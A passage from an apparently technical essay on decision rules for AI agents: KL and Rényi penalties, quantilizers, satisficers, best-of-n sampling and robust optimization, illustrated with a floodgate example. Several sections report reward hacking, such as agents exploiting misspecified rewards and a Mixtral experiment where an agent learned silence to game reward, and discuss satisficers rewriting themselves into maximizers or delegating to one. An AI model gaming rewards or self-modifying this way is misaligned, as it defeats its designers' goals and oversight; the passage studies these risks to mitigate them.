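Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average reward a policy can gain from a broad class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept the measured reward closer to the true one than the KL penalty did. As its order increases, Rényi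 divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, the quantity that the exponential mechanism limits.

### When the base is only an imitation

A penalty that keeps a policy close to its base is only as safe as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base that has learned to imitate trusted people. Suppose those people would never switch off a flood alarm, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives switching it off a probability of 0.1%. A policy that switches off the alarm with that same probability has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people.

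The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose the river has never frozen while the imitator was watching. Everything it has seen fits the hypotheses "act as these people do" and "act as these people do until the river freezes, then do whatever gets the most reward" equally well. A careful Bayesian imitator has to give the second hypothesis some weight, perhaps one millionth. An agent that follows this hypothesis has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14, however long it continues after the river freezes.

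More data wouldn't help much, because something simple that has never happened before can always happen next. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL limit needed to rule out such behaviour therefore rises extremely slowly with the amount of data.

They tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent playing a teacher got a reward for cheerful replies from a student, played by Mixtral. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation. With a limit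 of 10, the agent did the same less reliably. Another model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the original Mixtral to these agents in 89% and 85% of cases respectively.

In longer conversations, the silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence, not the amount per token. (The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward.)

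A limit on total variation would be worse, even with a perfect base. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can put 1% of its probability on the most rewarding action even if the trusted people would never take it. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules that action out.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. If one of those models gives zero probability to switching off the alarm, so does the imitator, and so must any policy with a finite divergence from it. The imitator's probabilities may then sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, which is very likely if the agent sets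 the standard for plausibility low enough, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it might also prevent a very capable system from using its full abilities.

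## Choosing among good-enough options: satisficers and quantilizers

Softmax gives the best option the highest probability, even if it is only slightly better than the others. An agent can instead treat several options as good enough and ignore which of them is best. Whether this makes its choices steadier depends on how it picks among them.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it satisficing a year later. Simon thought that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level, consider options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it. The seller raises the minimum if good offers are common and lowers it if they are rare.

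A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose value reaches a set level. This leaves open what the agent does when several options qualify, or none. Suppose the floodgate operator's level is −12. Opening the gate is always worth −10, so an operator who considers opening first will open it every day, even in a drought. An operator who considers leaving it closed first will do so as long as that is worth at least −12, which holds when the flood probability *p* is at most 0.12. If the level is −5, neither option qualifies once *p* exceeds 0.05, and the operator has to lower the level.

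### The set of nearly best options

The operator can also set the level relative to the best option, for example by counting any option within 2 of the best as good enough. Leaving the gate closed then qualifies up to *p* = 0.12, and opening it qualifies from 0.08 upwards. The set of good-enough options therefore stays the same around the tie, whereas the set of best options loses a member as soon as *p* moves away from the tie.

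The same reasoning works for any tolerance ε above zero. If a change in belief shifts every option's value by at most η, the best value also shifts by at most η, so the gap between any option and the best grows by at most 2η. Every option that was within ε − 2η of the best is still good enough. The set of options that fall short of the best by strictly less than ε is therefore lower hemicontinuous, a property that the set of best options lacks. This argument requires the values to vary continuously with the belief, so it fails in Stanca's example with unbounded losses.

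With only two actions, the set of good-enough options still changes abruptly at 0.08 and 0.12. It changes gradually if the operator can randomize. Below *p* = 0.10, opening the gate with probability *x* loses *x*(10 − 100*p*) on average, so any *x* up to 2/(10 − 100*p*) is good enough. Above 0.10, the same calculation gives a minimum for *x*.

| Flood probability *p* | Good-enough probabilities of opening |
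|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 0.07 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.13 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 to 1 |

The ends of these ranges move continuously, so a continuous policy can stay inside them. The operator with the gentle ramp stays well inside, losing at most 0.625 on average, with the largest loss at *p* = 0.075 and 0.125. A ramp twice as steep would halve that loss. With *n* options, softmax at temperature ε/ln *n* is always within ε of the best, so it also chooses continuously from the good-enough mixtures.

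A satisficer that doesn't randomize still has a jump in its choices. If the operator leaves the gate closed as long as this is worth at least −12, the jump moves from 0.10 to 0.12. The operator then switches only when switching gains 2, whereas a maximizer switches at the point where the two options are equally good. Choosing with equal probability among the good-enough options only splits the jump into two jumps of half the size, at 0.08 and 0.12.

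### Staying with the current action

If the estimate of *p* fluctuates around a threshold, an operator may open and close the gate every day. One remedy is to keep the current action until another is clearly better. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Suppose the operator moves the gate only when the other position is better by more than 2. A closed gate then opens when *p* rises above 0.12, and an open one closes when *p* falls below 0.08.

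This stops the flapping. If the true chance of a flood is constant and every estimate is off by less than 0.02, the estimates all lie within a range narrower than 0.04. They can't cross both thresholds, so the gate moves at most once. The operator never loses more than 2 a day by waiting. If each move of the gate costs 2, a maximizer who looks only one day ahead will follow exactly this rule.

But the choice now depends on past beliefs as well as the current one. Two operators who both put *p* at 0.10 may have their gates in opposite positions, because one estimate came down from 0.13 and the other came up from 0.05. A small error can also have a lasting effect. If the estimate peaks at 0.121 and then settles at 0.10, the gate stays open for the rest of the season, whereas with a peak of 0.119 it would have stayed closed.

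### Aiming for a target

A satisficer may still maximize, because the best option reaches the required level whenever any option does. The SatisfIA project, which the mathematician Jobst Heitzig helped to start, studies agents that aim for a target instead. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) explains that there may be no utility function that an advanced AI system could safely maximize. The agent therefore gets a measurable quantity and a value that the quantity's expected total should equal.

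Any feasible target is easy to hit in a bad way. The agent could toss a weighted coin between the plan that maximizes the quantity and the plan that minimizes it. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) points out that an agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The post's own algorithm looks for less extreme actions:

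1. For each action, work out the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach after taking it.
2. Give each action its own aspiration. This is the current target if it lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the target and one whose aspiration is at or above it. Randomize between them so that the average equals the target.
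4. After seeing what happens, rescale the aspiration to the range that is still within reach.

In the post's example, an agent wants to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to a market and buy three or six, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. The average number of apples it can get ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and is 0 if it stays at home. If the agent picks staying at home and walking as its two candidate actions, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it picks staying at home and the bus, it always takes the bus. If it reaches the market, it aims for an average of 3.75 apples by buying six with probability 1/4 and three otherwise.

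The algorithm provably hits the target if the agent's world model is correct. If the bus really arrives only half the time, the agent that always takes the bus gets 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5, so the result changes gradually with the error. The action may not. Suppose the agent picks the bus and walking, and its target is 2.99. This is in the bus's range but just below the range for walking, so it always takes the bus. With a target of 3, both ranges contain the target and the agent tosses a coin. Its probability of walking jumps from 0 to 0.5. A slight change in its belief about how many apples a pack holds can have the same effect. (The post notes that any other probability would also do when both ranges contain the target, so a designer could smooth out this jump.)

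*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Many actions usually fit such a target, and the agent can choose among them by safety criteria, such as how unpredictable it could make its surroundings if it failed. Dima and colleagues advise against optimizing these criteria and suggest a softmax over them instead, reasoning that a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

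### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may not remain one. A maximizer in its place would do at least as well by the satisficer's own utility function. If the satisficer has trouble reaching its target level of utility, turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way to get there.

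A commenter, BruceyB, gives the example of Sally, a game show contestant who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is too low. She can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for 10 and so have an expected prize of 9.

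Other commenters reply that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy before the toss. But she would then act like a maximizer, at least in this case. When she can reach her level without changing, she has no reason either to become a maximizer or to avoid becoming one.

Another suggestion is to cap the utility itself, so that the agent maximizes the expected value of its paperclips up to a limit of nine. This agent would prefer nine certain paperclips to a one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101, whereas a satisficer that looks only at the uncapped average would accept the gamble. But the capped agent is still a maximizer, and Armstrong worries that it might count its nine paperclips obsessively to become ever more certain that it has them.

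An agent that aims for exactly 2.5 apples would miss its target if it became an apple maximizer, but it might still build a helper that maximizes closeness to the target. *Aspiration-based designs 1* acknowledges that the agent might cause others to maximize, and treats a rule against this as outside the project's scope for now.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits how often an agent can do anything unusual. A quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution, which might describe how often trusted people take each action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition:

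1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Go down the list until the base probabilities add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, count only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Divide these probabilities by *q*, so that they sum to 1, and draw an action.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the agent approaches a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero base probability. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, the agent takes *a* with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, for any *q*.

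Taylor's guarantee follows directly from this cap. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative and which the agent's utility may leave out entirely. Then

expected harm = sum of P(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ sum of (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected harm under the base distribution)

Suppose trusted operators choose among 100 plans for a season, and one plan, which they adopt 1% of the time, ruins fields worth 1,000. Their average loss from that plan is 10. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes an average loss of at most 100, and a maximizer that ranks the plan first causes a loss of 1,000.

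The proof doesn't depend on how the agent ranks plans, so the guarantee holds even if its world model is completely wrong about every plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, for example, can raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in a hundred million. This cap also holds for heavy-tailed rewards, where a penalty on KL divergence can fail.

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a rule gave some action a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, the guarantee would fail if all the harm came from that action. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore stay within this limit, and the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

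### How far a small error moves a quantilizer

Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions and *q* = 0.1. The quantilizer picks each of the top ten with probability 0.1. An error that swaps the ranking of the first and second actions doesn't change these probabilities, but it would move all of a maximizer's probability from one action to the other. An error that swaps the tenth and eleventh moves 0.1 of the quantilizer's probability.

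Many near-ties at the cut-off can make the change much larger. If the top 20 actions have almost the same value, a tiny error could replace the top ten with the next ten, and the policy would change by 1.

A bound exists if the base distribution spreads out the values near the cut-off, so that any interval of values of width *w* there contains at most *Lw* of the base probability. The bound also assumes that an error changes no action's value by more than ε.

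1. The cut-off moves by at most ε, for the same reason that the best value does.
2. An action that drops out of the top fraction was above the old cut-off and is now below the new one. Its old value was therefore at most 2ε above the old cut-off.
3. Such actions have a total base probability of at most 2ε*L*. The quantilizer multiplies base probabilities by 1/*q*, so its policy moves by at most 2ε*L*/*q*.

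(Counting the actions that enter as well as those that leave halves this bound. If the cut-off rises, fewer actions can enter, and if it falls, fewer can leave.)

For example, suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so *L* = 0.01. With *q* = 0.1, an error of 1 in the values moves the policy by at most 0.2. An error of 0.01 in the agent's belief changes the values by at most 1, so the same bound applies. Multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 would not change this bound, because the values would spread out in proportion.

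The floodgate has only two actions, so it doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose trusted operators open the gate 30% of the time and *q* = 0.5. Below *p* = 0.10, leaving the gate closed ranks first and fills the top half, so the quantilizer never opens it. Above 0.10, opening ranks first, so the probability of opening the gate jumps from 0 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 at the tie. The quantilizer also leaves the gate closed 40% of the time even when a flood is certain, because its choice depends only on which option is better, not by how much.

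A quantilizer's harm guarantee holds on both sides of such a jump. Its protection against rare disasters comes from the cap on how much more likely it can make any action than the base distribution does, and would be the same even if its policy jumped at every belief.

### Limits of the guarantee

Taylor's proof assumes that any effects the agent's utility leaves out can only be harmful. Suppose trusted operators follow two routines equally often. One does 100 units of hidden harm and the other does 100 units of hidden good, so the average hidden harm is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that ranks the harmful routine first will always follow it. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as *c*, the guaranteed result gets worse by *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 100 units here.

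Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, not from anything in between. In a separate post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a general, autonomous system could do astronomical good or harm, so imitation would be the safe choice. Carey leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks meet Taylor's assumption.

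The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If trusted people cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cause one every 10,000. A smaller *q* makes the agent more useful but loosens the cap. If the base distribution comes from a model that imitates people, the quantilizer inherits the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, that the model may give some probability to things the people would never do.

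Repeated use can multiply the risk. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and trusted operators take each one with probability 0.05. They take all ten about once in ten trillion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that draws anew at every step could take each step with probability 0.5, and all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Harm that adds up from day to day doesn't compound like this, because its total stays within 1/*q* times the total under the base.

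One remedy is to draw a whole ten-step plan at once, so that the factor of 1/*q* applies only once. The probability of the disaster would then be at most one in a trillion. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and *Aspiration-based designs 1* argues that quantilizing over whole policies soon becomes intractable.

Armstrong's objection applies here too, because a quantilizer might hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* replies that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is very rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

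I think this reply works for a single decision but not for a long series of them. The rule doesn't penalize delegating, and a plan to delegate may well rank near the top. If trusted people would delegate once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may do it once in 1,000, which gives it about a 63% chance of delegating at least once over 1,000 decisions. Delegating may also be common in the base distribution, since engineers often build optimizers and a quantilizer that imitates engineers might do the same.

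Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. A car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. A pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximized the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks. The quantilizers, which learned from the top fraction of human games, did better than these agents on the real goal. But an agent that imitated all the games did somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks, and a quantilizer (with *q* = 0.01) clearly beat it only on the hopping task. This was unexpected because pinball is the only task that meets the guarantee's assumption about hidden harm.

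### Best-of-n sampling

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests that sampling *n* actions and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. Language model developers already use this method widely, under the name best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

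Best-of-*n* has a similar cap. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the *n* draws, which happens with probability at most *n* times the answer's base probability. Expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of the base. Best-of-*n* can still return low-ranking answers. Best-of-10 returns an answer from the top tenth about 65% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always does.

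The policy of a best-of-*n* sampler also changes more gradually than a quantilizer's. With 100 equally likely actions and *n* = 10, the sampler returns the best action with probability 0.096 and the second-best with probability 0.087. An error that swaps these two actions shifts less than 0.01 of the probability, and swaps further down the list shift even less. If the density of action values is at most *L* everywhere, an error of ε changes the winner of a batch only if the runner-up is within 2ε of it. The probability of this is at most 2ε*Ln*, which is the quantilizer's bound with *n* in place of 1/*q*.

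In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show why raising *n* eventually makes answers worse. Squared error is never negative, so the argument about harm applies to it too. If the reward model's squared error averages 0.01 on ordinary answers, it can average up to 0.25 on the winners of best-of-25, which is a typical error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment with school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with *n* and then fell, although the winners' scores kept improving. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know in advance where the decline begins, especially for an individual question.

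They propose giving each answer its base probability times (score − λ)/β if its score is above a cut-off λ, and zero otherwise. β controls how cautious the rule is, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that this rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. The rule is also continuous in the scores. If no score changes by more than ε, the cut-off moves by at most ε, so the factor multiplying each base probability changes by at most 2ε/β. The policy therefore moves by at most ε/β, even if there are many near-ties. If scores range from 0 to *R*, no answer becomes more than 1 + *R*/β times as likely as under the base, so the rule also caps harm. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, close to that of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1.

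Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline by comparing the highest scores of right and wrong answers. Even if wrong answers score lower on average, they can fill the top ranks if their scores vary more. For example, suppose half the answers are right and each group's scores are normally distributed. Right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows what a quantilizer would get.

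| Fraction *q* | Lowest score in the top fraction | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.16 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.045 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.012 | 4 | 6% |

Moderate selection helps here, but strong selection is much worse than none. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible patterns, in which stronger selection always helps, always hurts, helps and then hurts, or hurts and then helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, and proves that this improves on best-of-n in a deliberately simplified model.

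Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than an ordinary answer from the same model. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is about as good as any method can be, but it still gets worse if *n* is too large. To fix this, they draw *N* answers and return a random one from the top *N*/*M*, which is approximately a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. Because *M* stays fixed, the developer can increase *N* without loosening the cap.

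Win rate is suitable for comparing ordinary answers, but it counts a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one as one loss each. A method can therefore have a nearly perfect win rate and still do great harm in rare cases. The cap is the relevant figure for that risk, and for best-of-1,000 it allows up to 1,000 times the harm of the base.

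## Choosing for the worst plausible world: robust optimization

A quantilizer's cap on harm works whatever the agent gets wrong, whereas robust optimization addresses particular errors. The agent lists the beliefs it can't rule out, works out how badly each option could do under any of them, and chooses the option with the best worst case.

### Maximin expected utility

Daniel Ellsberg described a puzzle in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. Another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the second urn explains this, because its chances of red and blue would both have to be below 1/2, but they must add up to 1.

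A set of beliefs does explain it. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. With a prize of $100, a bet on either colour is then worth $30 in the worst case, against $50 for the first urn. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing this way. Under maximin expected utility, an agent takes the option with the highest value of

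min over beliefs *P* in the set of EU(option under *P*)

Watson and Holmes note that a set with only one belief gives ordinary expected utility. The rule Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 is at the other extreme, because it considers the worst possible state regardless of the evidence. Watson and Holmes call this extreme pessimism.

Suppose the floodgate operator's estimate of *p* may be off by 0.03 in either direction. Opening the gate is worth −10 whatever *p* is. Leaving it closed is worth −100 × (estimate + 0.03) at worst. At an estimate of 0.06 that is −9, so the operator leaves the gate closed. At 0.08 it is −11, so the operator opens it.

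This guarantees the operator an expected value of at least −10, as long as the true chance is within 0.03 of the estimate. A maximizer with an estimate of 0.099 would leave the gate closed, and its expected value could be as low as −12.9.

The operator's choice still jumps, but at an estimate of 0.07 instead of 0.10. Tossing a coin to decide doesn't remove the jump, because the worst belief is the estimate plus 0.03 however often the operator opens the gate, and one of the two actions is better under that belief.

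### Ambiguity sets

Operations researchers call this approach distributionally robust optimization, and they call the set of beliefs an ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The resulting choice depends heavily on which beliefs are in the set.

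A moment ambiguity set contains every distribution with specified averages. Owhadi and colleagues' bell-curve example showed that distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can differ widely in the probability of extreme results. If a river's level has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that it reaches 5 metres could be as high as 1/17, or about 6%, but only if the level is always either 2.875 metres or 5 metres. Real rivers don't behave like that. Kuhn and colleagues object that moment sets always include such implausible distributions, even when there are plenty of data to rule them out.

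Other sets contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution, usually taken from the historical record. One family of distances, the φ-divergences, averages a convex function φ of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. As *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes, choosing φ(*t*) = *t* ln *t* gives the KL divergence. No distribution in a KL set gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference. If the reference is a record with no floods, every distribution in the set gives floods zero probability, however large the radius.

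A Wasserstein set avoids this problem because it lets probability move to nearby levels. The operator in the earlier example put a 20% probability on a level of exactly 5.000 metres when it should have been on 5.001. A Wasserstein radius of 0.0002 metres is enough to include the correct belief, so a robust operator with that radius would open the gate.

### Why the jump remains

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, explain that a robust rule is typically also the best rule for one particular belief, which they call the worst-case prior. Suppose the agent can randomize and the ambiguity set is compact and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Then:

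1. Let *v* be the highest floor that any policy can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, *v* is also the lowest value, over the beliefs in the set, of what a maximizer with that belief would expect.
2. Let *P*\* be the belief where this lowest value occurs. No policy can do better than *v* under *P*\*.
3. The robust policy gets at least *v* under every belief in the set, including *P*\*. So it is a best policy for *P*\*.

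The robust agent therefore makes the same choice as a maximizer that uses *P*\* instead of the estimate. In the floodgate example, *P*\* is the estimate plus 0.03, and the choice jumps when *P*\* reaches 0.10.

The worst-case belief can also be one at which the two actions tie. Suppose that opening the gate costs 10 in dry weather but nothing in a flood, and that a flood behind a closed gate costs 90. The actions still tie at a flood probability of 0.10, but opening the gate now does worst in dry weather, while keeping it closed does worst in a flood. For every estimate between 0.07 and 0.13, *P*\* is exactly 0.10. The operator opens the gate with probability 0.9, which gives an expected payoff of −9 whether or not there is a flood.

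This operator produces a hedged policy, but the policy still jumps. The probability of opening rises from 0 to 0.9 at an estimate of 0.07, and from 0.9 to 1 at 0.13.

### When robust choice is smooth

If the gate can open by any fraction *a* at a cost of 10*a*², a maximizer opens it by 5*p*, until it is fully open at *p* = 0.2. A robust operator first adds 0.03 to the estimate, so at an estimate of 0.09 it opens the gate 60% of the way instead of 45%. The fraction changes equally gradually for both operators, because the smoothness comes from the quadratic cost rather than from robustness.

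But robustness can supply the curve itself. Hansen and Sargent use a penalty in place of a fixed set. An imaginary opponent may pick any belief *Q*, but pays for moving away from the agent's own belief *P*. The agent takes the option with the highest value of

min over *Q* of [EU(option under *Q*) + ξ × KL(*Q*, *P*)]

The opponent does best by multiplying each state's probability by exp(−*U*/ξ), where *U* is the option's utility in that state, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. This makes bad states more likely, and a smaller ξ strengthens the effect.

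Take the original floodgate with ξ = 100. An operator who must either open the gate or leave it closed switches at *p* = 0.061, all at once. An operator who can randomize does something different. The more often the gate opens, the less a flood matters, and the less the opponent gains by making one likelier. The best probability of opening turns out to be the one at which the opponent's distorted chance of a flood is exactly 0.10:

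P(open) = 1 − (ξ/100) × ln((1 − *p*)/(9*p*))

| Flood probability *p* | Probability of opening, ξ = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.039 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 1 |

If we cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, the set of flood probabilities is again an interval, and the jump returns.

A rounded ambiguity set also works. Suppose an investor divides money between two funds and thinks the two estimated returns may be off by up to 3 percentage points in total, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If *w* is the share in the first fund, the worst error lowers the investor's return by 3 × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) points, which is smallest for an even split. The investor puts 62% in the first fund if its estimated return is 1 point higher, 77% if it is 2 points higher, and 100% if it is 3 or more points higher. An investor who maximized the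 estimated return would put everything in the first fund if its estimate were even slightly higher.

As the possible error grows, the best split gets closer to even. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post, summarizes a general result of this kind by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. The post uses this result to argue against paralysis, because doing nothing is only one of the options and should get only an equal share if its outcomes are as uncertain as the others'.

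### Minimax regret

Maximin judges each choice by its worst possible result. Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage in 1951, judges each choice by how far its result could fall short of the best available choice's. Let *x* be the probability of opening the floodgate, *e* the estimate of *p*, and *r* the largest possible error in that estimate. Suppose the interval from *e* − *r* to *e* + *r* includes 0.10.

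1. If the true chance *p* is below 0.10, the gate should stay closed, and the expected regret is *x* × (10 − 100*p*). It is greatest at *p* = *e* − *r*, where it equals 100*x*(0.10 − *e* + *r*).
2. If *p* is above 0.10, the gate should open, and the expected regret is (1 − *x*) × (100*p* − 10). It is greatest at *p* = *e* + *r*, where it equals 100(1 − *x*)(*e* + *r* − 0.10).
3. Raising *x* increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives *x* = (*e* + *r* − 0.10)/(2*r*).

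With *r* = 0.03, the probability of opening rises linearly from 0 at an estimate of 0.07 to 1 at 0.13, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/(2*r*), or about 17. The operator with the gentle ramp from 0.05 to 0.15 was following this rule with *r* = 0.05.

Posterior sampling gives the same odds. If the operator thinks every flood rate between *e* − *r* and *e* + *r* is equally likely, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.10 is (*e* + *r* − 0.10)/(2*r*). So an operator who distrusts probabilities over the interval acts the same way as one who spreads them evenly over it.

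The result depends on what counts as regret. The derivation compares each action with the best one for the true chance of a flood. An operator could instead compare it with the best one for the weather that actually came. The regret is then 10 for opening the gate in dry weather and 90 for leaving it closed in a flood. These are the same as the losses in the example where the worst-case belief was the flood probability at which the two actions tie, so the probability of opening jumps to 0.9 at an estimate of 0.07.

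If the operator judges the rule before seeing any data, a sharp threshold may minimize the greatest expected regret, because random errors in the estimate already spread the choice over both actions. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead uses average squared regret, which counts large regrets more heavily. The best rule is then always a mixture, and the share of people who get a treatment is a logistic function (softmax with two options) of a multiple of the *t*-statistic, the estimated benefit divided by its standard error.

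### Treating a population

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in public policy. His *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) describes a hypothetical disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time to experiment.

If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the population saves exactly half. Splitting the population therefore reduces the greatest possible regret from the whole population to half of it. Maximin recommends the same split, because the best possible result is the same whichever treatment works. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that maximin and minimax regret coincide only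 in special cases like this one.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) considers a planner who has data on two treatments, with some results missing. Under minimax regret, the planner gives everyone the same treatment only if it does better whatever the missing results are. Otherwise, the planner splits the population between the two, and a treatment's share rises with its observed success.

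Manski notes that a single patient can't be half treated, and the same limit applies to an operator with one floodgate. An agency with 100 similar dams could open 50 of the gates, but this operator can only toss a coin, after which the gate is either open or shut. The toss halves the expected regret from the wrong action, but some people will feel that it achieves nothing. An operator who refuses to randomize and follows minimax regret will switch at an estimate of 0.10, exactly as a maximizer would.

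Randomizing also protects the agent only if the world can't respond to the result. In Ellsberg's puzzle, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability 1/2 whatever is in the second urn, unless somebody can swap the balls after seeing how the coin landed.

### Entropy as protection against wrong rewards

Adding an entropy bonus to expected utility gives softmax, and a KL penalty does the same with a base distribution in place of equal probabilities. Several papers have shown that an agent with either term is also a robust agent, one that expects an opponent to tamper with its rewards. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed this for the entropy bonus. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to any concave objective, including those that train an agent to imitate an expert.

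Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly what the opponent may do. Suppose the agent maximizes expected reward − β × KL(P, P₀), where P₀ is the base. The opponent subtracts an amount Δ(*a*) from the reward of each action, subject to

sum over actions of P₀(*a*) × exp(Δ(*a*)/β) ≤ 1

The agent's expected reward after the tampering is then never less than its original objective, penalty included:

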